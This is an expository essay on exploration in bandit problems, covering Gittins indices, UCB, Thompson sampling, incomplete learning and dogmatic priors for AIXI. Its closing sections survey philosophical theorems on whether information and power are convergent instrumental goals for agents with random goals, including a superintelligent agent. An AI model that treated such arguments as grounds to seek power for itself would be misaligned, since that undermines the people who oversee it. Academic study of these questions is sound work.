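People with opposite aims can start with the same index and bonus. A poisoner counts a doctor's failures as successes, but both begin with the same uniform belief about an untried medicine. After one failed treatment, at a discount factor of 0.9, the doctor's bonus for that medicine is 0.167, while the poisoner, whose belief is now Beta(2,1), has a bonus of 0.133. Both still want to learn more, but they now value the same evidence differently.

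### Where the theorem fails

Real trials have a finite number of patients, and the number left falls whichever medicine the doctor prescribes, so a medicine she isn't using loses some of its value as a source of information. Villar and colleagues describe the usual adjustment, a finite-horizon index that limits the stopping time to the number of patients left. This index is exact for one unknown arm against one known arm, and it reproduces the break-even payoffs for one to four patients. When both arms are unknown, the index rule can choose the wrong one.

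*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a counterexample to the index rule's optimality with two arms and only two pulls. Payoffs are normally distributed around each arm's true average with variance 1. The learner's belief about arm A's average has mean 0 and variance 1, and its belief about arm B's has mean ν and variance 1/2. The indices are 0.195 for A and ν + 0.113 for B, so the index rule starts with B when ν is above about 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only when ν is above about 0.116.

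Suppose ν is 0.10. Starting with A gives an expected total of about 0.335, and starting with B gives about 0.318. While the learner pulls A, B's index drops from 0.213 to 0.100, because only one pull is left and its result can't inform a later one. Weber's proof does not allow an arm's charge to fall when nobody has pulled that arm. The optimal learner also explores more here, since it gives up 0.10 on the first pull to learn about A, while the index rule chooses B. The practical loss is often small. In Lattimore's simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two strategies behaved almost identically.

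Correlated arms cause a deeper problem, because pulling one arm can change what the learner believes about the others. In one example, exactly one of four slot machines pays 1 every time, and the other three never pay. A fifth machine always pays 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 or 0.04, depending on which of the four is the good one. Considered alone, the fifth machine can't have an index above 0.04, while each of the other four has an index of 0.77 at a discount factor of 0.9. The index rule therefore tries the four in turn, for an expected total of about 8.60. A learner can expect about 9.03 by pulling the fifth machine once, solely for what it reveals about the other four, and then pulling the good one every time.

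Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, discuss a practical case of this kind, in which an engineer searches for the best setting of a system that is expensive to test, and each test also gives information about similar settings. They report that these correlations completely invalidate the proof, although a rule based on the index still matched or beat most of its rivals in experiments. They also discuss problems in which testing an option and using it are separate acts. If the learner must pay to open a box before taking the prize inside, the index rule is optimal. If the learner may also take a box unopened, the best choice for one box can depend on what the others hold, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method for solving it is known.

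Switching costs also break the proof. If changing medicines means retraining nurses, a medicine's value depends on whether the doctor is already using it, and it changes as soon as she stops. Merging the charges also now incurs switching costs. Weber's descending order involves six switches between the two arms. Taking the 7 after the two 5s instead of before them would save two switches and lower the discounted total by only about 0.22 at a discount factor of 0.9, so even modest switching costs make the descending order a bad choice.

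In all these cases the Bellman equation still defines an optimal policy, provided that the state includes everything relevant, such as the number of patients left or the medicine in use. That policy may still give up immediate reward for information, but switching costs can remove the reason to do so. In the earlier case with two patients left and an established cure rate of 55%, the experiment stops being worthwhile if the switching cost of going back after a failure exceeds about 0.017 of a cure.

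### Exploration by design

Most algorithms used in practice follow simpler rules than the index, with built-in exploration. The simplest is *epsilon-greedy*. With some small probability ε the learner picks an arm at random, and otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The random choices don't depend on past results, so it experiments as often on an arm with 400 successes in 1,000 pulls as on one with two successes in five. If ε is fixed, it keeps experimenting at the same rate throughout, including on the last pull.

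An *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's estimate and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Villar and colleagues simulated, the bonus after t patients is

√(2 × ln t / n)

where n is the number of results on the arm, plus two for the uniform starting belief. Suppose that 10 of the first 100 patients took one medicine and 90 took the other. The bonuses are 0.88 and 0.32, so the doctor prescribes the less familiar medicine unless its estimate is more than 0.56 lower. If its ten results split evenly, the Gittins index at a discount factor of 0.99 justifies a sacrifice of at most 0.15.

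*Thompson sampling* randomizes more selectively than epsilon-greedy. The learner draws one possible success rate from its belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it chooses each arm with the probability, under its beliefs, that the arm is best. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* distinguishes this raw version, common in machine learning, from a tuned version that biostatisticians prefer. The tuned version raises each probability to a power that climbs from 0 at the start of the trial to 1/2 at the end, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one of two medicines has a 20% chance of being better, the raw version gives it to 20% of patients, while the tuned version gives it to about 41% halfway through the trial and 33% at the end.

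Villar and colleagues compared several rules in 10,000 simulated trials of 148 patients, with true cure rates of 30% and 50%. Giving everyone the better medicine would have cured 74 patients on average.

| Rule | Patients on the better medicine | Average cures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50.1% | 59.2 |
| Tuned Thompson sampling | 68.5% | 64.9 |
| UCB | 72.1% | 66.0 |
| Greedy | 78.2% | 67.8 |
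| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 |
| Finite-horizon index | 87.8% | 70.7 |

The greedy rule cured more patients on average than UCB or tuned Thompson sampling, which explored too much for a trial of this length. But its results varied more than those of the Gittins index, with a standard deviation of 12.0 cures against 7.1, because it sometimes settled early on the worse medicine. The Gittins rule can also make permanent mistakes. Both index rules did better than the greedy rule and UCB because they explored more than the greedy rule but less than UCB.

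### When a built-in bonus matches an instrumental one

The gap between UCB and the index closes as learners become more patient. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves this for arms with normally distributed payoffs and beliefs. If the learner's belief about an arm's average payoff has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then as γ approaches 1,

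index = μ + Φ⁻¹(γ) × σ + an error that shrinks to zero

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the top 1−γ of a normal distribution. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formula puts the index 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at a level that the learner thinks the arm has only a 1% chance of exceeding. A Bayesian UCB rule is also an estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

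The proof bounds the index using two simpler cases. A learner who discovered the arm's true average from a single pull would pay at least as much to play as a real learner, which gives an upper limit. A learner who pulled the arm for a fixed number of rounds, then either kept it forever or quit, could do no better than the optimal learner, which gives a lower limit. For a very patient learner, the loss from those early rounds is tiny compared with the gain from an excellent arm, so the two limits meet.

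A designer who adds a suitable UCB bonus therefore gives a patient learner nearly the same preferences among arms that it would have worked out from reward alone. With normal payoffs and beliefs, the bonus also doesn't depend on which outcome the learner wants. Reversing the goal changes the sign of μ but not σ, so learners that want high payoffs and learners that want low payoffs give each arm the same bonus. The poisoner and the doctor differed after one failure because beliefs about success-or-failure payoffs lack this symmetry.

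But the match holds only in the limit, and it can be poor at ordinary discount factors. Success-or-failure arms, which Russo's theorem doesn't cover, show how large the gap can be. Under a uniform belief, an arm has a 1% chance of a success rate above 0.99, but its index at a discount factor of 0.99 is only 0.87. Russo warns that UCB rules can explore wastefully when rewards are noisy and the horizon is short, because they don't carefully account for either.

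Early exploration in a long run is therefore poor evidence of whether a learner seeks information as a means to reward or because a designer built in a bonus. Shortening the horizon makes the difference easier to see. Lattimore points out that the finite-horizon index falls towards the plain estimate as the end approaches, whereas the UCB bonus on an unpulled arm keeps growing. A learner that only maximizes reward has no reason to explore on the last pull, but a UCB learner may still choose a less familiar arm.

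## When the best policy stops exploring or never starts

An arm's information bonus shrinks as results come in. Once the bonus is smaller than the reward the learner would give up by pulling that arm again, the learner stops exploring, possibly with a wrong belief. *Incomplete learning* means settling permanently on one arm without finding out that another is better. Greedy learners are prone to it, but so are learners that follow the optimal policy. With some starting beliefs, the optimal policy never explores at all.

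### Dropping a good medicine for good

Suppose an established medicine cures 55% of patients, a doctor's belief about a new medicine's cure rate is uniform, and her discount factor is 0.9. The new medicine's Gittins index starts at 0.703, so she tries it first. If the first patient does not recover, the index falls to 0.500, which is below 0.55, and she switches to the established medicine. She then learns nothing more about the new one, so she never prescribes it again.

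If the new medicine cures 90% of patients, she drops it after the first patient 10% of the time. Every later patient is then 35 percentage points less likely to be cured. She can also make this mistake after an early cure. After one cure and one failure the index is 0.635 and she continues, but a second failure lowers it to 0.516 and she stops. In this example she drops the medicine as soon as failures outnumber cures, or slightly sooner after a long, evenly balanced run. For a true cure rate θ above 1/2, the chance that failures ever outnumber cures is (1−θ)/θ, which gives the minimum figures in the third column.

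| True cure rate | Dropped after one patient | Ever dropped (at least) | Cures lost per later patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 67% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 43% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 0.35 |

The mistake is most common where it does the least harm. The doctor also reasons correctly. After one failure, she believes the new medicine has only a 20% chance of being better than the established one. To avoid dropping good medicines, she would have to keep prescribing the new one after a failure, and in most such cases it is worse.

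She would still accept information that she could get without prescribing the new medicine herself. If a colleague reported that another patient had recovered on the new medicine, its index would rise to 0.635 and she would start prescribing it again.

A more patient doctor makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index is still 0.70 after one failure and 0.57 after two, and it falls below 0.55 only after a third failure in a row. A medicine that cures 90% of patients has a one in a thousand chance of failing with its first three patients.

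### Why discounting leads to incomplete learning

Economists first encountered this problem in pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a shop that doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price may never learn which price is best, even if it follows the optimal policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a wider class of problems and found that the learner's beliefs eventually converge, but not always to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of these problems.

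Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, proved a sharper result for independent arms and geometric discounting, where each arm's payoffs follow one of finitely many distributions. Whenever an optimal learner picks an arm, there is a positive probability that the arm will remain an optimal choice forever. The learner may therefore never have a reason to switch to another arm.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a more general class of bandits. Suppose two arms have different average payoffs and a learner following the Gittins index pulls both infinitely often. Its estimates then approach the true averages and both bonuses shrink to zero, so the worse arm's index eventually stays below the better arm's. But the learner would then stop pulling the worse arm, which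 contradicts the assumption. It must therefore abandon one of the two arms at some point.

The abandoned arm can be the better one. With positive probability, a finite run of bad luck pushes the better arm's index below the other arm's true average. The learner then switches, and the better arm's index stays frozen at its low value. There is also a positive probability that the other arm's index never falls below that value. The probability of both events together is positive, so an optimal learner sometimes ends up on the worse arm for good.

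This argument needs a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, almost any policy collects infinite total reward over an infinite horizon, so mathematicians compare average rewards or let the discount factor approach 1. Jacko credits Kelly with the only exact formula for the optimal policy, which Kelly published in 1981 for an infinite horizon. Kelly showed that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy for success-or-failure arms approaches always pulling the arm with the fewest failures, with ties going to the arm with the most successes.

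Learning is complete under this rule. Any arm with a success rate below 1 eventually fails often enough for the learner to return to the others, so the learner pulls every arm infinitely often and its estimates approach the true success rates. But this continued exploration permanently lowers its average reward. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.55, the arms fail on average once every 10 and once every 2.2 pulls. To keep the failure counts equal, the learner must use the worse arm for about 18% of pulls forever, which gives an average reward of 0.84 instead of 0.90. A learner with a discount factor just below 1 follows the same rule for a long time but eventually abandons an arm.

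Whether complete learning counts as a success therefore depends on the objective. Jacko distinguishes a school of research, following Robbins, that puts identifying the better arm ahead of collecting rewards during learning. The schools that follow Berry and Gittins weigh the two against each other, using the horizon or the discount factor. A learner judged only by its long-run average reward can explore for a million pulls without lowering that average, since no finite number of pulls affects it, but under discounting the reward given up on each exploratory pull counts.

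### Beliefs that rule out the first try

Unlike the doctor in the example, who tried the new medicine, a perfectly rational agent can have beliefs under which it never explores. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs such beliefs for AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with some probability for every computable environment and then maximises expected discounted reward. The paper's *dogmatic prior* assigns most of the probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it.

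For example, suppose a doctor always prescribes medicine A and believes that prescribing medicine B even once would probably make every later treatment fail, including treatment with A. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible average reward and 1 the best, Leike and Hutter choose a small number ε and give the threatening environment a probability of 1/(1+ε). Trying B is then worth at most

ε/(1+ε)

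because it is worth nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the threat has a probability of 91% and trying B is worth at most 0.091. If the doctor expects A to cure more than 10% of patients, she should never try B.

No amount of experience with A weakens this belief. While she prescribes A, the threatening environment and the ordinary one assign the same probabilities to what she observes, so the odds between them stay the same. Leike and Hutter note that such an agent still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, but it never learns about the actions it avoids. They conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a nonzero expected reward, and that the same problem affects Bayesian agents in general.

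They also prove that, for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. So an observer who sees an agent pull the same arm for its whole life can't conclude that it is irrational or doesn't care about reward, because it might have unusual beliefs.

### Are such beliefs too contrived to matter?

One objection is that nobody would hold these beliefs unless a theorist had designed them, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that the priors in their proofs should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes them unnatural. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language. One could accept a language only if short programs can translate between it and an ordinary language in both directions. Dogmatic priors do fairly well on this test. With ε = 1/1000, translation in one direction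 takes only 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of the policy's description, and "always prescribe A" is a very short description. The test also requires somebody to choose the ordinary language first.

The reply works better in a strict bandit problem. The threat to the doctor is that one dose of B will change what A does, and in a bandit no pull changes any arm. A doctor who knows this can't hold the dogmatic belief. She can at most be very pessimistic about B itself, and patience can overcome that. Suppose she gives B a probability q of curing everyone and otherwise expects it to cure no one. One patient settles the question, and B's index is

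q / (1 − γ + γq)

With q = 0.05, the index is 0.34 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 0.84 at γ = 0.99. If A cures 55% of patients, a doctor with γ = 0.9 never tries B, while a doctor with the same beliefs and γ = 0.99 starts with it. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches 1 for any q above zero. With the dogmatic prior, trying B is worth at most ε/(1+ε) at any discount factor.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains how the horizon matters in environments with finitely many states where the agent can always return to earlier states, so no mistake is permanent. A bandit, with its single state, is the simplest example. Hutter had proved that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs optimally in all of these environments if it looks further and further ahead as it gets older. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent if its horizon stays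 bounded.

Geometric discounting keeps the learner's horizon bounded. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next 22 pulls carry about 90% of the remaining weight, no matter how many pulls the learner has already made. If the reward on pull t instead has a weight of 1/t², the horizon grows with the number of pulls made. After 100 pulls, 90% of the remaining weight falls on roughly the next 900 pulls, and after 1,000 pulls it falls on roughly the next 9,000. The learner therefore has more and more reason to resume testing arms it had set aside.

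The reply is therefore right about agents that never explore because they fear a catastrophe. In a bandit, that fear contradicts the rules of the problem. But the reply doesn't account for incomplete learning, because the doctor who dropped a good medicine after one failure started with a uniform belief, which is far from dogmatic.

### An agent that explores early and then stops

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a fairly ordinary prior. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start (round 0), and smaller and smaller probabilities to later starting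 rounds.

Cohen and colleagues measure value as average reward per unit of discounted time. Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once at the start, and then keeping it only if it pays, is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the risky action in round 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting round up to 100 and raises the probability that the action will never pay to 102/103. In any later round, trying it once more is worth at most

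102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore stops exploring for good, even if the risky action will start to pay in round 200.

The best policy stops exploring well before round 100. Another try is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1 in 11 chance of producing a reward. After a failed try in round m, the chance that the action will ever produce one is 1/(m+3), so a failure in round 8 or later ends exploration permanently.

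This is not strictly a bandit, because the risky action's payoff can change over time, though the agent's choices don't cause the change. In a strict bandit with the same payoffs, one try would reveal everything. Here the agent can never settle the question permanently, so a reward-maximising agent eventually stops checking. Leike describes a general theorem of this kind by Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". For any prior that gives every computable environment some probability, there are computable environments in which a Bayes-optimal agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and then misses a later improvement.

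Researchers have responded by adding exploration to the agent. One design, BayesExp, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Leike proves that a version of Thompson sampling also closes the gap to the best possible value, on average, in every environment the agent considers possible. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can be more sensible to stop exploring where exploration could destroy the agent, but no action in a bandit problem can do that.

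### When a greedy learner finds out anyway

In some bandit problems, the learner can find the best arm without deliberately exploring. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when this happens. In a *structured* bandit, the learner knows in advance something about how the arms' average payoffs are related, so results on one arm can carry information about another. The paper represents this knowledge as a finite list of possible worlds, each giving an average payoff for every arm. Its greedy learner picks the world that best fits the data so far and pulls the arm that is best in that world.

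Their condition for success is *self-identifiability*. A suboptimal arm is self-identifiable if knowing its true average payoff would be enough to prove that it is suboptimal. The problem is self-identifiable if every suboptimal arm is. In that case, the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of pulls.

Suppose medicine A cures 40% of patients, medicine B cures 60%, and the doctor knows that the two rates add up to 100%. Even if she starts by prescribing A to everyone, the results will eventually show that A cures 40%, so B must cure 60%, and she will switch to B. Hirling and colleagues' two symmetric coins had the same structure, and there too the best policy was simply to choose the coin that looked better.

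Without the known total, the problem is not self-identifiable. A learner that only pulls A can never tell the true world, where B cures 60%, from one where B cures only 30%, because A cures 40% in both. Slivkins and colleagues call the second world a *decoy*, meaning a possible world in which the arm that is worse in the true world is best and has the same average payoff as in the true world.

Suppose the doctor tries each medicine on one patient and then always prescribes the one with the higher observed cure rate. If A's patient recovers and B's does not, B's observed rate is 0 and A's will always stay above 0, so she never prescribes B again. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and she then loses an average of 0.2 cures on every later patient. Her expected regret therefore grows without limit, by at least 0.032 cures per patient.

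Slivkins and colleagues prove that whenever a decoy exists, a greedy learner with one initial sample of each arm has a positive probability of staying on the wrong arm forever. Their general lower bound on this probability can be extremely small, so the theorem does not show that such failures are common. They also find that greedy learners fail in almost all instances of several widely studied structures, including one in which payoffs are a linear function of known features of the arms. Greedy learners are more likely to succeed when they see varied cases, such as patients with different characteristics, because the variety leads them to try different treatments anyway.

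Self-identifiable problems are easy for nearly any learner. Slivkins and colleagues show that an algorithm only has to avoid pulling an arm once it knows the arm's payoff and knows that another arm is better. The learner gets the information it needs as a by-product of seeking reward. Good performance on these problems is therefore not evidence that it would give up reward for information, so a designer testing for information seeking would have to use a problem with a decoy.

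### Learners with only a few turns each

A learner's incentive to explore depends on its own horizon, however long the problem continues. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a sequence of agents who each make a fixed number of choices and then leave. Every agent sees all the earlier results, shares the same starting beliefs and maximises only their own expected payoff. The model is meant to describe people such as shoppers who read reviews, or users who try a few ways of prompting an AI system and then share what worked.

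Agents who make one choice each behave together like a greedy learner. With two or more choices, an agent has some reason to explore early in their turn, but Banihashem and colleagues prove that this exploration does not add up to enough, even over thousands of agents. Their main model has two success-or-failure arms, a small cost for each pull, and the option of skipping a round. For any fixed number of choices per agent, the agents have a positive probability of giving up on the better arm after a limited number of pulls, and regret averaged over the starting beliefs grows in proportion to the number of agents.

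Suppose a hospital has an established medicine that cures 60% of patients and a new one whose cure rate is unknown. Each doctor treats four patients, tries to cure as many of those four as possible, and then hands over the notes. The first doctor has a uniform belief about the new medicine's cure rate, so trying it is worthwhile if the established one cures less than 61.6%. She starts with the new medicine, but switches to the established one if her first patient does not recover. After that failure, the threshold for the next doctor is only about 42%. He never tries the new medicine, and neither does anyone after him, because none of them adds anything to the notes about it. One doctor with a thousand patients would have continued after the first failure, since she would expect to use the results herself.

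Agents explore too little for the group whether they care about the total of their rewards, the best one or the worst one, though there are exceptions. If each arm's payoff is fixed and each agent makes two choices and counts only the better result, the first agent tries both arms and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

### How much exploration a reward can justify

The horizon and the prior can make up for each other. For the all-or-nothing medicine that cures everyone with probability q and otherwise no one, the doctor should try it instead of an established 55% medicine if q is above

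0.55 × (1−γ) / (1 − 0.55γ)

A doctor who does not count future patients needs a probability of 55%. At a discount factor of 0.9 she needs 11%, and at 0.99 only 1.2%. Patience therefore makes information seeking reasonable under a much wider range of beliefs, but for any discount factor below 1, some beliefs are too pessimistic to justify the first try. If the established medicine's results revealed what the new one would do, the doctor would not need to try the new one to find out, however patient she was.

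Even when all these conditions favour exploring, there is a limit to how much reward a learner should give up for information. Take the earlier doctor with a uniform belief, a discount factor of 0.9 and an established medicine that cures 55%. If she had to choose one medicine for everyone, knowing the new medicine's exact cure rate in advance would be worth about 1.01 discounted cures. That value would fall to 0.55 after one cure on the new medicine, or to 0.30 after one failure, so either result lowers the value of further information. Unlike a chess robot, which can nearly always use more processing power, a doctor who already knows both cure rates gains nothing from another experiment.

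## Theorems on whether most goals favour information

The doctor and the poisoner want opposite things, yet a colleague's free report on one patient was worth 0.058 to both. Calling information a convergent instrumental goal requires a result about most goals, not just two. Several authors have tried to prove one, either for information or for power in general. The results they can prove depend on whether the information is free.

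### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before acting. P(e) denotes the probability of seeing evidence e, and U(a, e) denotes the agent's expected utility from act a after seeing e.

value of choosing now = the maximum over acts of [the sum over e of P(e) × U(a, e)]

value of looking first = the sum over e of P(e) × [the maximum over acts of U(a, e)]

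An agent who chooses now must take the same act whatever the evidence would have been, while one who looks first can take the best act for each e. Every term in the lower sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the upper one, and the total is strictly larger unless a single act is best for every e. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent who looks first to a government that can give each US state the tax system that suits it best, which will do at least as well as one that must impose the same system everywhere.

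The proof does not depend on what the agent values. U can measure cures, deaths or paperclips, so the theorem applies to every goal and requires no assumption about which goals are common. It is the best support for the claim that information is worth having, but it allows the value of information to be zero, as it was for both the doctor and the poisoner when the established medicine cured 70% of patients.

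Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea back to two manuscript pages by the philosopher Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. It points out that the proof assumes that looking does not change the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who must keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. Bandits meet this condition by definition, since no pull changes an arm. The proof also makes the less safe assumption that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

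### Who might refuse free information

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes an agent, Ann, who is not certain how she will update. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and somebody offers to show her the first toss. If it lands heads, she ought to raise her probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. A small bet on heads that wins or loses $1 would then be worth about 33 cents. But Ann fears that she might overreact, become 90% confident and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Since she now thinks the probability should be 2/3, she values that bet at −$2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7, she should refuse to look at the first toss.

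The doctor with one patient left is in less danger, because she has only two medicines to choose from. If the established one cures 55%, overreacting to a good report does no harm, since she should switch to the new medicine anyway. If it cures 70%, she should stay with it even after a good report, and overreacting would lower the patient's chance of a cure by about 3.3 percentage points. In that case the report has no value to her if she trusts herself not to overreact, and a slightly negative value if she doesn't. The gambler's fallacy, which is expecting a failure to follow a cure and a cure to follow a failure, is more dangerous. In the 55% case, it would lead her to prescribe the wrong medicine after either report, so she should refuse the report if she thinks she is more than 35% likely to make this mistake.

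Ahmed and Salow's counterexample uses a clock that is hard to read. It has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1. Someone who looks first will buy the losing bet, while someone who doesn't look will sensibly buy neither. The example requires an agent who cannot tell exactly what its own evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether this is possible. This problem shouldn't arise in a success-or-failure bandit, where the learner sees plainly which result occurred.

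Other exceptions come from unusual theories of choice. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case called Pay for Ignorance. A reliable predictor gave an agent 100 paperclips if it expected the agent to hand back one paperclip later, and nothing otherwise. The agent follows evidential decision theory, so it picks the act that would be the best news. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand back the paperclip, because that is evidence that it received the 100. If it knows the prediction, it will keep the paperclip, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If the agent plans by working out what its later self will do, it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction and ends up with 9 instead of none. A bandit problem contains no such predictor, and the learner's choice is not evidence about how good the arms are.

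A risk-averse agent who cares less about each additional cure still maximises expected utility, so Good's theorem applies to it. Risk aversion can lead an agent to reject free information only if the agent breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, for example by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neth cites work by Wakker and others on such agents. Even they have no reason to reject free information when a single patient will either recover or not, because anyone who wants a cure prefers a higher overall chance of one.

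### What a randomly chosen agent would pick

Good's theorem shows that no expected-utility maximiser loses from free information, but not how many would gain. To study that question, Tarsney imagines a *random agent*, an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities for the possible outcomes are drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. It must not rule out any region of possible goals, and must give zero probability to agents who value every outcome equally. When two options tie, the agent picks between them at random.

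Suppose some standard, such as power, ranks one position above another. Tarsney calls the standard *weakly convergent* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly convergent* if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely convergent* if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every draw that meets the conditions.

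Tarsney then defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a *lottery* assigns a probability to each final outcome. A position gives more power if it offers a larger set of lotteries. "Larger" can mean several things, and he proves a different result for each.

| Lotteries in the more powerful position | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|
| All those of the other position, and more | Strict |
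| All those of the other position, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

The top row holds because the best lottery in the smaller set is still available in the larger one, so no agent does worse, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcome to another can do better by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Relabelling means swapping outcomes, so that the power to cause one outcome counts the same as the power to cause another.

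Free information fits the top row. An agent who receives it can always ignore it, so every lottery available without it remains available. Tarsney concludes that information can expand the set of available lotteries but cannot shrink it, and that his theorems include the convergence of information as a special case. He does not claim that information always adds a lottery, let alone that it always leaves room to spare.

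### An observed pull and a blind pull

To make this precise, suppose a doctor in a bandit problem has two patients left and has decided to give the first one the new medicine, about which she has a uniform belief. In an *observed pull*, she learns before choosing the second patient's medicine whether the first patient recovered. In a *blind pull*, she must choose without knowing. The first patient takes the same medicine and the result counts equally in both cases, so the pulls differ only in what she knows when she makes the second choice.

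If the established medicine cures 55%, the blind pull gives 0.500 + 0.550 = 1.050 expected cures. The observed pull gives 1.108, as in the earlier two-patient calculation, so the observation is worth 0.058. If the established medicine cures 70%, she will use it next whatever she sees, so the observation is worth nothing. The observation has value to her only when the established cure rate is between 1/3 and 2/3, and its value peaks at 1/12 of a cure when that rate is 1/2.

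Tarsney's random agents can have stranger goals than the doctor's. There are four possible outcomes: both patients recover, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. After a blind pull, the agent has two plans for the second patient, the new medicine or the established one, but observing the result gives it four, since the prescription can then depend on what it saw. Random mixtures of the four observed plans form a parallelogram in the space of lotteries, and mixtures of the two blind plans form one of its diagonals.

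The observed pull therefore offers strictly more lotteries, unless the established cure rate is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, when the parallelogram collapses into the segment. But the parallelogram doesn't extend beyond the segment in every direction, because treating the second patient can't change the first patient's chance of recovery. So a preference for the observed pull is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

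An agent gains from observing if it would choose a different medicine after a recovery than after a failure. If goals are drawn symmetrically and no two outcomes tie, this is true for exactly half of all goals. Agents with the other goals are indifferent and choose at random, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal picks the observed pull with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%.

That figure is the same whether the established medicine cures 55% or 70%, but different agents gain in each case. At 55%, the agents who gain are those whose wishes for the second patient do not depend on the first patient's result, such as the doctor and the poisoner. At 70%, those agents gain nothing, but an agent who wants both patients to have the same result does. It prescribes the established medicine after a recovery and the new one after a failure, which raises its chance of a match from 0.667 to 0.683. The observation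 also makes new lotteries available to the doctor at 70%, but it is worthless to the doctor because none of them has a higher expected number of cures.

### Gallow's case against convergence

Gallow accepts that some things would be useful for many goals, but he thinks this shows little about behaviour. He says that power is trivially worth having if it requires no sacrifice, but so are birthday candles. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He therefore separates the claim that something would be instrumentally valuable from the claim that pursuing it would be instrumentally rational. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes what would help realise a goal from what an agent will pursue. He adds that agents have several goals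 at once. Money would be useful to him, for example, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

Tarsney answers that his results have some bearing on what an agent would give up, since an agent for whom the larger set of lotteries is strictly better will accept some small loss or risk to get it. In the bandit, the doctor would give up at most 0.058 of a cure for the observation at 55%, and nothing at 70%.

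To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of her desires for the possible worlds, and the weights add to zero. If her desires are independent and each is equally likely to be above or below a common average by any given amount, that sum is equally likely to be positive or negative. With one patient left, random desires therefore favour neither medicine, which matches the split between the doctor and the poisoner.

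Gallow assumes that utilities are independent and balanced around an average. Tarsney requires neither, so his random agents may be easy or hard to please. Suppose they choose between a certain outcome and an even gamble between two others. Two thirds of agents prefer the gamble if exactly one of the three outcomes is good, and two thirds prefer certainty if exactly one is bad. Gallow's symmetry assumption rules out both populations. Tarsney uses similar examples to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still be convergent.

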